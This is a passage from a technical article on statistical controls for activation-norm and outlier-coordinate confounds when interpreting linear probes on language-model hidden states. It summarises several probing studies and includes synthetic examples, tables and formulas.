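A fourth synthetic population, D, illustrates this. It uses the vectors of population C, in which each of 1,000 coordinates shifts slightly with the label. Each vector is rescaled to a length drawn from the norms of population B, which average 50 for the negatives and 58 for the positives. The new lengths depend on the class but are otherwise unrelated to the direction. The norm separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.998. The best linear probe still weights all the coordinates equally and scores 0.987, as it did in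 C. It makes almost no use of the norm, because lengthening a vector only moves its score further from zero, upwards for most positives and downwards for most negatives.

### Three tests of a trained probe

Three tests can distinguish D from B. All of them keep the probe's weights as they are and use held-out examples.

1. Compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the norm, separately in each class.
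2. Take pairs of one positive and one negative with nearly equal norms, and count how often the probe scores the positive higher. This is the probe's AUROC on *norm-matched pairs*.
3. Rescale the test vectors and score them again. Scaling them all to one length removes the norm. Giving each positive the norm of a random negative, and each negative the norm of a random positive, reverses the difference.

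The correlation between score and norm has to be computed within each class. Across all of population D it is 0.75 because both are higher for positives, but within each class it is close to zero.

| Population | Norm-only baseline | Probe | Within-class correlation | Norm-matched pairs | Scaled to one length | Norms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one outlier coordinate | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.987 | 0.16 |
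| B: length along a shared direction | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| C: a small shift in every coordinate | 0.5 | 0.987 | near 0 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| D: C's directions with B's lengths | 0.998 | 0.987 | near 0 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

In B, swapping the norms reverses the ranking almost completely. In D, the same swap has no effect.

The tests give different results for A. The outlier makes up most of the norm, so vectors with equal norms must have nearly equal outliers, and matching leaves little signal for the probe. After scaling to one length, the outlier still takes up a larger share of the vector in the positives, so the probe separates the classes well. Rescaling removes only the overall length, while matching removes everything that varies with the norm, including a coordinate that drives it. A large gap between the two results therefore suggests an outlier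 coordinate, which the single-coordinate baseline can confirm.

Scaling the test vectors to one length and scoring them with the original probe, its weights fixed, shows what that probe relied on. Training a new probe on unit vectors shows what information is available after removing the norm, since the new probe may use information in the vectors' direction that the original did not use. Keeping the original probe also avoids the estimation error that comes with retraining. If the pipeline standardises its inputs, the rescaling has to come before that step.

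Norm-matched pairs can be scarce. With 1,000 examples of each class in B, only about 520 of the million possible pairs have norms within 0.1 of each other, and many of them reuse the same negatives with large norms and positives with small norms. Bootstrap intervals should therefore come from resampling examples rather than pairs.

### Matching and balancing

Researchers can also hold magnitude fixed when they train the probe. *Balancing* divides the range of norms into bins and, in each bin, keeps equal numbers of positives and negatives by discarding some of the larger group at random. If a share p₊ₖ of the positives and a share p₋ₖ of the negatives fall into bin k, and the classes are equally large, the share of each class that survives is

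Σₖ min(p₊ₖ, p₋ₖ).

For Gaussian norms with equal spread and narrow bins, the fraction of examples kept is 2Φ(−d′/2), where d′ is the difference between the two classes' mean norms in standard deviations. This is about 63 per cent when the norm has an AUROC of 0.75, 36 per cent at 0.90, and 10 per cent at 0.99. The examples kept are also unusual, since they are mostly the longest vectors of the short-norm class and the shortest of the long-norm class.

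Losing data lowers a probe's score even if magnitude plays no part. If balancing cuts a dataset from 1,000 training examples per class to 100, the score of a difference-of-means probe on a signal like C's would fall from 0.98 to 0.90 solely because its weights are less accurate. The right comparison for a probe trained on balanced data is therefore one trained on the same number of examples drawn at random.

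Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, included this control in a study of whether language models encode when they learned something. They gave 16,000 famous people made-up aliases and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about half of them, then about the other half. They then trained linear probes on the activations to classify whether an alias came from the first or the second stage, and tested them on aliases that were not in the probes' training data.

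The norm alone separated first-stage from second-stage aliases only weakly. At the last token of the prompt, it averaged 15.43 for the first stage and 16.14 for the second, a gap of 0.635 standard deviations. Under the Gaussian formula, this gap gives the norm an AUROC of about 0.67, and the best threshold would classify about 62 per cent of the aliases correctly. In a version with six training stages, probes at this token distinguished the first stage from the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, far more than a gap of this size could explain.

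Krasheninnikov and colleagues then balanced six properties of the activation vector at once: its norm, its largest value, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its coordinates. They tried between 5 and 75 bins per property. The balanced probes did clearly worse than probes trained on equally small random samples at only two of the last ten token positions. Balancing seven properties of the model's output scores, such as their entropy and maximum, affected the same two positions more strongly.

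Balancing six properties jointly is difficult, though. Even five bins per property make 5⁶ = 15,625 cells for about 12,800 training examples. The properties are related, so the examples occupy fewer cells, but coarse cells still leave differences in these properties between the classes, and fine cells require discarding most of the data. The study also balanced only the training data and tested all the probes on the same unbalanced set, so the results don't show accuracy at equal magnitude.

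A simpler result from the same study avoids both problems. At the third token from the end of the prompt, the average norm was 11.31 in both groups, yet the probes reached about 70 per cent. Together with the balancing results, this is good evidence that magnitude cannot explain the whole effect, though it probably contributes at a couple of positions.

### Comparing examples within bins

Binning can also be applied to the test set without discarding anything. Let Aₖ be the probe's AUROC within norm bin k, which holds n₊ₖ positives and n₋ₖ negatives. The average over all pairs that share a bin is

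A_within = Σₖ n₊ₖ n₋ₖ Aₖ / Σₖ n₊ₖ n₋ₖ.

Bins that contain only one class drop out of both sums.

The main danger is making the bins too wide. When population B is split into five bins with equal numbers of examples, the two lowest contain almost only negatives and the two highest almost only positives, so nearly all the usable pairs come from the middle bin, where norms range from about 51.7 to 56.3. Within that bin, the norm itself still has an AUROC of about 0.94, and the probe scores about 0.85 even though it detects only the norm. The bins are too wide if the norm's own AUROC within them is well above 0.5.

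### Partial correlation and regression

The *partial correlation* between the probe's score s and the label y, holding the norm n fixed, is

r_sy·n = (r_sy − r_sn·r_yn) / √((1 − r_sn²)(1 − r_yn²)),

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation over the whole dataset. It is the correlation between what is left of the score and what is left of the label after subtracting the best straight-line prediction of each from the norm. It uses every example and needs no bins. In population B it is zero. In C it is 0.85, and in D it is 0.58.

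The method removes only a straight-line relationship between the score and the norm. If a score rises with the square of the norm, part of that dependence remains and looks like additional information. Adding squared or higher terms, or a separate term for each norm bin, reduces this risk.

A common shortcut is to regress the probe's score on the norm and compute the AUROC of the residuals. This can badly underestimate what the probe adds when the norm predicts the label well. In D, the slope is 0.54 because positives have both higher scores and higher norms. Subtracting this trend lowers the probe's AUROC from 0.987 to 0.65, even though the probe hardly uses the norm. Including the label in the regression fixes the problem, because the slope then reflects only how score and norm vary together within a class. This slope is about zero in D, so the AUROC stays at 0.987. In B it is 0.8, and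 subtracting the trend leaves an AUROC of 0.5, as it should.

Regression can also handle several variables together, and Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They trained a probe on two Qwen3 models to predict whether a long mathematical argument would end in the right answer. A wrong answer counted as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50 per cent chance of being right. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 81 per cent of the failures in which a single step had made recovery practically impossible, compared with 47 per cent of those in which another continuation could still have succeeded.

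The two kinds of failure might also differ in length, difficulty, where the answer appeared, and the highest chance of success the model had reached. Subhnil and colleagues compared the two kinds within bins of that highest chance, then fitted a logistic model with all four variables. The difference in miss rates fell from 34 percentage points to 12.5 (interval 10.4 to 14.3). The four variables accounted for most of the raw gap, but a clear difference remained. None of them measures activation magnitude, but the norm could be added to such a model in the same way.

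All these methods control only for what the researcher measures. A coordinate that differs between the classes only in sign does not change the norm, so controlling for the norm does not remove its effect. The model should therefore also include the value of the best single coordinate.

### Adding the probe's score to a magnitude-only model

The most direct measure of what a probe adds is the improvement it brings to a model that already has the magnitude. With p the probability that an example is positive, the researcher fits two logistic regressions,

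log(p/(1 − p)) = a + βn

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + βn + γs,

and compares them on held-out data. The scores s used to fit the second model must come from a probe that did not train on the same examples. Otherwise the scores will look more reliable than they are, and the model will give them too much weight.

For Gaussian scores with equal spread in both classes, the result depends on three numbers: the norm's separation d₁, the probe's separation d₂, and the within-class correlation ρ between norm and score. The squared separation of the best combination exceeds that of the norm by

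(d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²).

A probe therefore adds nothing when d₂ = ρd₁, as happens when its score is the norm plus noise. In population B, d₁ is 4, ρ is about 0.83, and d₂ is 3.3, so the gain is zero. In population D, ρ is close to zero, so the probe adds nearly its full squared separation of 9.9.

The magnitude-only model has to be good, since a weak baseline makes the probe look more useful. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probe with classifiers trained on eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a flexible classifier based on decision trees. Logistic regression on the same features scored lower and would have made the probe's advantage look larger. A magnitude-only model should similarly let the prediction rise and fall with the norm, in case one class contains both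 the shortest and the longest vectors.

A probe may not outperform a baseline that uses a single number. When Subhnil and colleagues tried to locate the step at which an argument became unrecoverable, no single probe did better than a rule based only on the argument's length.

### The ceiling

AUROC is a poor scale for these gains when the baseline is already near 1.0. Suppose the norm and the probe each score 0.99, which corresponds to d′ = 3.29, and are independent within each class. Their squared separations add, so combining them doubles d′² from 10.8 to 21.6 but raises AUROC only from 0.99 to 0.9995.

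Partly overlapping signals gain even less.

| Within-class correlation of norm and probe | Combined d′² | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.8 | 0.9900 |
| 0.8 | 12.0 | 0.9929 |
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 0.9964 |
| 0 | 21.6 | 0.9995 |

Adding a second, equally strong signal to one with an AUROC of 0.99 leaves the AUROC unchanged if the two are identical and raises it by only 0.0095, to 0.9995, if they are independent. With 100 test examples of each class, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.99 is about 0.005. The difference is easier to see in error rates. Adding the independent signal reduces the share of examples on the wrong side of the best threshold from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the share of pairs in the wrong order from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000.

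*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports results that show the same compression in real data. The study measures how much hidden states (activation vectors) add to a baseline. That baseline uses only information available without access to the activations, so it contains no measure of magnitude. One task asked a model to name the catalogue identifier of a cyberattack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

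Li and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression on each of five sources: the answer itself, its format, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Another logistic regression combined the five scores. They then added the score of a probe on the hidden states as a sixth input and left everything else unchanged. They kept all answers to the same prompt in the same split, and trained the combining model only on scores for examples that the models that produced them had not seen.

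The last column of the table lists squared separations, calculated from the AUROCs with the Gaussian formula. These values are rough because the scores may not be Gaussian.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain in AUROC | Gain in d′² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers put into full statements | 0.9889 | 0.9780 | 0.9931 | 0.0043 | 1.7 |
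| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice, fuller baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 0.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that hidden states can detect errors well and still add little to a baseline, and they note that a baseline near the ceiling leaves little room for improvement. Converting AUROC to squared separation suggests that the ceiling explains most of the contrast between the tasks. For Llama, the gain in AUROC is about ten times as large on multiple choice with the fuller baseline as on identifiers, but the gains in squared separation are about the same. Restating each identifier as a sentence about whether it exists roughly triples the gain for Qwen, but this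 is easy to overlook because the increase is only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

The last two rows show how the gain depends on the baseline. Including Llama's whole response as well as the option it chose raises the baseline by 0.022 and reduces the gain by about a third. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals, the gain grew but the combined model got worse.

A fixed threshold for the gain can be impossible to meet when the baseline is close to a perfect score. Li and colleagues' stricter check required the lower end of the gain's interval to exceed 0.02, but on Qwen's identifier task the baseline was only 0.011 below a perfect score. Subhnil and colleagues required a probe to beat the best baseline without hidden states by 0.05. That rule would reject every probe if it were applied to a norm-only baseline of 0.99. A threshold on squared separation, or on the fraction of the baseline's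 errors that the probe removes, would work at any baseline score.

### Reading the four scores together

No published study appears to report the probe, norm-only, unit-normalised and single-coordinate scores together for a near-perfect probe. Aparin and Gaintseva reported the first three, but for probes with at most 92.8 per cent accuracy. Luo and colleagues compared full probes with single coordinates but did not test the norm. The table below gives the most likely source of a near-perfect probe score for each combination of the other three scores.

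| Norm-only | Unit-normalised | Best single coordinate | Most likely source of the probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | High | Much lower | Small shifts spread over many coordinates, as in C |
| High | Near 0.5 | Much lower | Length along a shared direction, as in B |
| High | Near 0.5 | High | Length, in vectors dominated by one coordinate |
| High | High | High | One outlier that is larger in one class, as in A |
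| Near 0.5 | High | High | One coordinate that changes sign between the classes or is too small to affect the norm |
| High | High | Much lower | Unclear: length and direction both separate the classes, as in D |

Interpreting the last combination requires the tests on the trained probe, because a linear probe could be using the length, the direction or both. This combination would also occur if several outlier coordinates each carried part of the signal, which can be checked by training probes on only a few of the highest-ranked coordinates.

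Squared separation, d′², is the best measure of whether two scores are close. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′² of 5.4, and an AUROC of 0.99 to a d′² of 10.8. A coordinate that scores 0.95 accounts for only about half of the squared separation of a probe that scores 0.99, even though their AUROCs differ by only 0.04.

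## When magnitude is part of what the model uses

If the baselines and the tests on the trained probe all show that a near-perfect score comes from vector length, the difference in length may be an accident of the dataset, or the network may represent the concept partly by magnitude. Baselines computed on a single dataset can't distinguish these cases.

### Nuisance and constituent

Magnitude is a *nuisance* for a label if it varies with the label only because of how the dataset was built. In the earlier example of texts that all end in a full stop, a massive activation at the last token could separate one-sentence texts from two-sentence texts. If the positives happen to be the one-sentence texts, a probe can score perfectly whatever the label is. Magnitude no longer separates the classes once both contain texts of both kinds.

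Magnitude is a *constituent* of the representation if it varies with the concept across datasets built in different ways, and if changing it while keeping the rest of the vector fixed changes what later layers compute about the concept. The sentiment neuron described earlier meets both conditions, because it tracked the opinion in ordinary reviews and controlled the opinion in generated ones.

A quantity that meets only the first condition is an *indicator*. An observer can use it to detect the concept, but the network's later computation doesn't depend on it. Engine noise, for example, indicates how hard an engine is working, but no part of the engine responds to the noise.

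### What normalisation removes

In most current language models, a normalisation step stands before every attention and MLP block, as well as before the final prediction. A block F therefore updates the residual stream as

h_new = h + F(norm(h)).

RMSNorm, described earlier, gives almost exactly the same output if h doubles in length. So does LayerNorm, which older models such as GPT-2 use instead:

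y_j = g_j·(h_j − m)/s + b_j,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, and g_j and b_j are learned constants. Doubling h doubles both h_j − m and s, so y_j stays the same. In both cases a block receives almost nothing about the overall length of h.

However, the addition h + F(norm(h)) uses the full vector, so the norm determines how far an addition of fixed size turns the vector. If two vectors point the same way but have norms of 10 and 100, and all the gains in RMSNorm are 1, the first block receives the same input from both and adds the same output, say (0, 5).

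| | Short vector | Long vector |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first block | (10, 0) | (100, 0) |
| Input to the first block | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| After adding (0, 5) | (10, 5) | (100, 5) |
| Change of direction | 26.6° | 2.9° |
| Input to the second block | (1.26, 0.63) | (1.41, 0.07) |

The second block receives two clearly different inputs, although the vectors initially differed only in length. In general, adding a perpendicular vector of length a to a vector of length r turns the original vector by an angle whose tangent is a/r.

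A difference in length at one layer can therefore become a difference in direction a few layers later. The effect is modest for length differences typical of probing studies. In population B, the synthetic example whose classes have average norms of 50 and 58, an addition of length 5 turns typical vectors by 5.7° and 4.9°. But many blocks make such additions, so a researcher who finds a pure length difference at one layer should also try the unit-normalised probe at later layers.

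### Why one large coordinate survives rescaling

In population A, the synthetic example with one outlier coordinate, the class difference survived rescaling to unit length because the outlier takes up a larger share of the vector in the positives. It survives RMSNorm for the same reason. With x for the outlier and N for the sum of the other squared coordinates, RMSNorm turns the outlier into

√d · x/√(x² + N),

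apart from the learned gain.

The next block receives an outlier of about 24.8 for the negatives and 26.7 for the positives. The larger outlier in the positives raises the norm by which RMSNorm divides the other coordinates, so their standard deviation falls from 0.62 in the negatives to 0.53 in the positives. The block therefore has access to the class difference in the outlier, and every other signal in the vector is about 14 per cent weaker in the positives.

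An outlier's normalised value levels off when the outlier dominates the vector. The two largest massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, 2,622 and 1,547, become about 55 and 33 after RMSNorm if they occur in the same vector, while a coordinate at the median of 0.2 becomes about 0.004. Making both outliers 10 per cent larger would hardly change their normalised values, but removing them would change the block's input completely. Later blocks can thus respond strongly to whether a massive activation is present but only weakly to its exact size, even though a linear probe on the raw vectors can use either.

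This makes a massive activation important to the network's computation, but it can still be a nuisance variable for a particular label. For example, if the activation depends on punctuation, a truthfulness probe that uses it is detecting punctuation.

### Swapping direction and norm

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested how much an activation's norm affects later layers. They took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts at each of layers 9, 18 and 27 of Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they gave one token the other's direction while keeping its own norm, or the other's norm while keeping its own direction. They measured the change in the model's output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Swapping directions changed the output between 87 and 2,560 times as much as swapping norms, and the ratio grew with depth. Naihin and Stambler attribute this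 growth to there being fewer layers left in which a change in norm can become a change in direction.

These ratios exaggerate the difference, because the two swaps don't move the vector equally far. If two tokens have a cosine of 0.5 and norms that differ by a tenth, swapping their directions moves a vector by its full length, while swapping their norms moves it by only a tenth of its length. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a tenfold difference in distance could produce a ratio of about 100 even if the network were equally sensitive to both swaps. Norm differences of about a tenth are realistic, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that the norm of the last token varied by 6 to 9 per cent in Llama and Qwen models.

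In a second experiment, with much larger changes of length, Naihin and Stambler either replaced a token's direction with a random one or multiplied its norm by factors from 0.5 to 5. Random directions did 2.2 times as much damage as rescaling at layer 9, 3.5 times as much at layer 18 and 11.6 times as much at layer 27. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost at right angles to the original, so it erases nearly everything the vector contained, and rescaling at layer 9 did almost half as much damage as that. Direction matters more than length in this model, but large changes of length also matter, especially in early layers.

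The swaps supported a wider argument about sparse autoencoders, the networks that rebuild activation vectors from a few active units. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum, so its score rises with the norm of the input. Naihin and Stambler replaced this with a score proportional to

‖h‖^a · cos(h, w),

where w is the unit's weight vector and training sets the exponent a. (They first subtract a learned centre from h.) An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary score, and 0 ignores the norm. At layer 18, a single exponent shared by all units settled at 0.26. When each unit had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. On eight text classification datasets, the best single unit then averaged 81.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder. Most units of the ordinary autoencoder had no counterpart in the new one, and 86 per cent of their activations fell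 on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms.

The learned exponents are weaker evidence about the language model itself. An autoencoder has to reproduce each vector at its full length, so a positive exponent may reflect only that requirement rather than what later layers use.

Naihin and Stambler also report three exceptions in which magnitude may carry a useful signal, though none is convincing yet:

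- On sentiment in product reviews, the ordinary autoencoder's best unit scored 0.915, compared with 0.880 for the version with separate exponents. But the version with one shared exponent, which also depends only weakly on the norm, scored 0.924. The norm alone was also close to chance on film-review sentiment in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments.
- At layer 9, the effect of removing a unit's direction from the vector correlated better with the ordinary score than with the cosine for most units. The removed component has the same size as the ordinary score, which favours that score from the start, as Naihin and Stambler acknowledge. The shared exponent at layer 9 was only 0.025.
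- In three models with LayerNorm, the cosine lost its advantage in the same test at deep layers. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean lets information about magnitude through, but they haven't tested this. The LayerNorm formula rules it out for overall length, so the cause would have to be something that varies along with length.

### A norm that tracks reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that the norm in the last quarter of a language model's layers measures how intensively the model is reasoning. The experiments use Qwen3 and distilled Llama models, which can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

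They first trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer and compared responses that contained such reasoning with responses that answered directly. They treated the units whose average activation increased most in the reasoning responses as reasoning units. Both these units' activations and the norm rose sharply in roughly the last quarter of the layers.

Their theoretical argument relies on four main assumptions:

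1. The autoencoder's output directions, one per unit, are nearly at right angles and have length one.
2. The autoencoder reproduces the activation vector with little error.
3. The average vector of a reasoning response is the average vector of a direct response plus a reasoning component, and the two parts are nearly at right angles.
4. The autoencoder's units fall into two nearly separate groups, one for the base content and one for reasoning.

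The first two assumptions lead to a lemma. If zᵢ is the activation of unit i, then

‖h‖² ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ².

This is Pythagoras' theorem in many dimensions. Two active units with activations 3 and 4 give a vector of length 5. The sum of squares is what Zhang and colleagues call the energy of the features. The other assumptions then imply that the total increase in the reasoning units' activations is proportional, within constant factors, to

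√(‖h̄_reasoning‖² − ‖h̄_direct‖²),

where each h̄ is an average over a whole response.

Adding any component at right angles to the existing vector makes the vector longer, whether the component concerns reasoning, grammar or token position. The lemma therefore applies to every kind of feature, and the link to reasoning comes entirely from the third and fourth assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions on Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B. The base component had a norm of about 186, the reasoning component about 117, and the cosine between them was 0.057. Their sum has a norm of about 225, which is 21 per cent longer than the base. The average reconstruction error was 8.7 per cent. If that is the length of the error relative to the vector, the theorem's allowance for error is about 16,800 in squared norm. This is slightly more than the difference it is meant to interpret, about 16,100,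 so the lower bound is zero. The true errors may be much smaller than this worst case, but with these values the theorem guarantees little, and the argument depends on the experiments.

Across all layers, the norm and the activation of the reasoning units have a correlation between 0.84 and 0.88 in four models, but both rise with depth, so depth alone could produce much of it. Depth should matter less for the correlation between the norm and the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction, because that was measured only in the last quarter of the layers. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues use this uncertainty as a sign of reasoning because it tends to be high at steps where several continuations are plausible. They also found larger norms in reasoning responses than in direct ones, and large norms in late layers at words such as "if", "then" and "but".

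They tested whether the high-norm states matter by multiplying these states by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers. As a control, they did the same to the states of an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy in per cent when they scaled down the states of 1 per cent of the tokens in each of these layers.

| Benchmark | No change | Random tokens | High-norm tokens |
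|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 66.3 | 43.3 | 30.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.1 | 90.3 | 86.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 85.3 | 75.4 | 52.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 58.8 | 46.8 | 11.4 |

Shrinking the high-norm tokens hurt performance more on every benchmark. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two conditions differed by at most 5 points at the same rate.

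The experiment shows that the high-norm tokens are important, but it can't show that their norm is the reason. If a model relies heavily on words like "if" and "then", disturbing those tokens would hurt performance whatever their norm. A better control would shrink the activations of tokens of the same kind that have ordinary norms. It would also treat tokens with massive activations separately, because their enormous norms are unrelated to reasoning.

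In the random condition, accuracy on AIME fell by 23 points. Multiplying a vector by 0.1 leaves the next block's input unchanged, so all the damage must come from later additions to the vector, which now change its direction by up to ten times as much. This is good evidence that norm affects later computation, even for tokens not selected for their norm.

Zhang and colleagues also used the norm to improve the models' answers without further training. They looked for *peaks*, tokens whose norm was unusually high compared with the others in the same response. One method passed the vector at a peak through the same layer again. Another added an earlier high-norm vector that pointed in a similar direction. A third generated several responses and chose the one with the highest total norm-based score. They report an average relative improvement of 4.51 per cent across benchmarks and 9.13 per cent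 on the harder ones. With repeated layers, for example, Qwen3-4B rose from 60 to 70 per cent on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 95.4 to 95.5 per cent on GSM8K.

These gains suggest that the norm identifies useful places to intervene. On the same AIME problems, adding earlier vectors at norm peaks raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 66.7 per cent, while steering guided by output uncertainty lowered it to 56.7 per cent. But the interventions don't isolate the effect of the norm. Repeating a layer adds computation, and adding another vector changes the direction as well as the norm. The score used to choose a response is summed over tokens, so it may also favour longer responses.

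### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Naihin and Stambler asked how much later layers respond to the norm, while Zhang and colleagues mainly asked whether an observer can use it to detect reasoning. Both findings can hold if blocks add reasoning-related components to the residual stream that are orthogonal to its existing contents. These components make the vector longer and also change its direction, so later blocks can use the change in direction without responding to the increase in length.

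The norm tracked reasoning most clearly in the last quarter of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, starting around layer 27. Swapping norms also had the least effect there relative to swapping directions. The late-layer norm therefore looks more like an indicator of reasoning than a constituent of it, as defined above.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that important tokens need a sharper separation between the scores of possible next tokens, and that training achieves this by making the vector longer. A longer vector would separate the scores if the model computed them directly from the residual stream. But Qwen and Llama models apply RMSNorm first, so lengthening the vector leaves the scores unchanged. Zhang and colleagues say that their account is incomplete and that a task's difficulty and subject both affect the norm.

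Shrinking tokens tenfold doesn't settle whether the model uses the norm, because that change is far outside the usual variation between ordinary tokens. A more direct test would rescale each high-norm token to the norm of a typical token in the same layer, keep its direction, and measure accuracy on reasoning problems. If accuracy stayed the same, the norm would be only an indicator. If accuracy fell by more than it does after equally large changes to other tokens of the same kind, the case that the model uses the norm would be much stronger.

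### Image models that differ in their use of magnitude

Magnitude has a clearer role when later computation uses vectors without normalising them first. The simplest case is averaging, where a token vector with twice the norm contributes twice as much. *Norm or Direction?* (Yu and Park, 2026) compares two image models, VMamba and MambaOut, that both average their final token vectors, one per image region, before classifying an image.

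Yu and Park rescaled single tokens to length one and passed them to the trained classifier. The average accuracy was 52.5 per cent for VMamba and 31.5 per cent for MambaOut. They then tested versions of both models trained for *segmentation*, which assigns a label to every point in an image. Segmentation is usually scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Removing the token norms before the final decoder lowered this score from 47.9 to 47.5 per cent for VMamba and from 47.1 to 41.5 per cent for MambaOut.

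MambaOut's decoder therefore relied on token length more than VMamba's did. This satisfies the second condition for a constituent better than any of the language-model results, although a decoder trained on unit vectors from the start might recover some of the loss. The norms also had different meanings in the two models, since MambaOut's longest vectors were mostly on the object in the image and VMamba's were mostly in the background.

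## What the baselines establish about the concept

Norm-only and single-coordinate baselines test two steps of a longer argument. It starts from a near-perfect probe score and concludes that a network represents a concept as a distributed code and uses it. The argument needs five premises:

1. A linear probe can recover the label on held-out data.
2. The norm does not carry the label.
3. No single coordinate carries the label.
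4. Nothing except the concept separates the two classes.
5. The network uses what the probe reads.

The baselines are relevant only to the second and third. A probe can pass both baselines and still detect the layout of a prompt rather than the concept, or detect the concept in a network that doesn't use it.

### Whether the probe has memorised the answers

A probe can score well on held-out data by memorisation if the same items appear in the training and test sets. For example, the word "the" appears in both sets for a part-of-speech probe. If the activation vector identifies the word, the probe can memorise each word's part of speech, even if the network encodes no grammar.

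In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict them. Since a word keeps its tag wherever it occurs, the probe can succeed only by memorisation. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this *control task*. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random tags. A small neural network probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, so almost all of its accuracy could have come from memorisation.

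Low selectivity does not always count against a probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study questions the assumption that control accuracy reflects only the probe, because random tags are easier to learn from a network that encodes word identity.

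Control labels can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activation vectors from a chain of reasoning would let a model recover the right answer when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control shuffles labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the vectors and their labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

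The same design would work for magnitude. A researcher could sort the examples into norm bins, shuffle the labels within each bin and train a control probe. The bins need to contain both classes, because shuffling the labels in a bin of only positives changes nothing.

Shuffling all the labels is the simplest control. It can reveal a fault in the procedure, such as test labels leaking into training, but it is easy to beat. In Yen's study of altered biographies, probes at layers 23 and 25 did better than probes trained on shuffled labels but no better than random directions, and Yen did not treat those layers as signal. Shuffling also breaks the link between the label and any confound, so a probe that detects a confound instead of the concept easily beats this control.

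### What low baselines leave open

A norm-only AUROC of 0.5 means that the norm does not steadily rise or fall with the label. A coordinate could still change sign between the classes, so the single-coordinate baseline is also needed. A high norm-only score does not show that the probe relies on length, as Population D illustrated. Rescaling the test vectors determines whether it does.

A low single-coordinate score rules out one dominant coordinate but not a small group. Training probes on small subsets of coordinates can reveal such a group.

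Together, the two baselines can therefore support a claim about where the label's information lies. They don't establish whether the label stands for the concept, and two studies from 2026 show that a perfect score can be badly misleading about that.

### Reasoning modes and benchmark formats

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation) differently. They used 250 deduction questions from LogiQA 2.0, 250 induction questions from ARC-Challenge and 250 abduction questions from αNLI. A linear probe on the last prompt token at layer 32 of 40 classified the questions by kind of reasoning with 100 per cent cross-validated accuracy.

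Each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a probe for identifying the benchmark has exactly the same labels and also scored 100 per cent. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject and layout. αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four, but the probe was still nearly perfect on the four-option questions alone.

Sahoo and colleagues then used linear regression to predict each activation vector from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3 per cent. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

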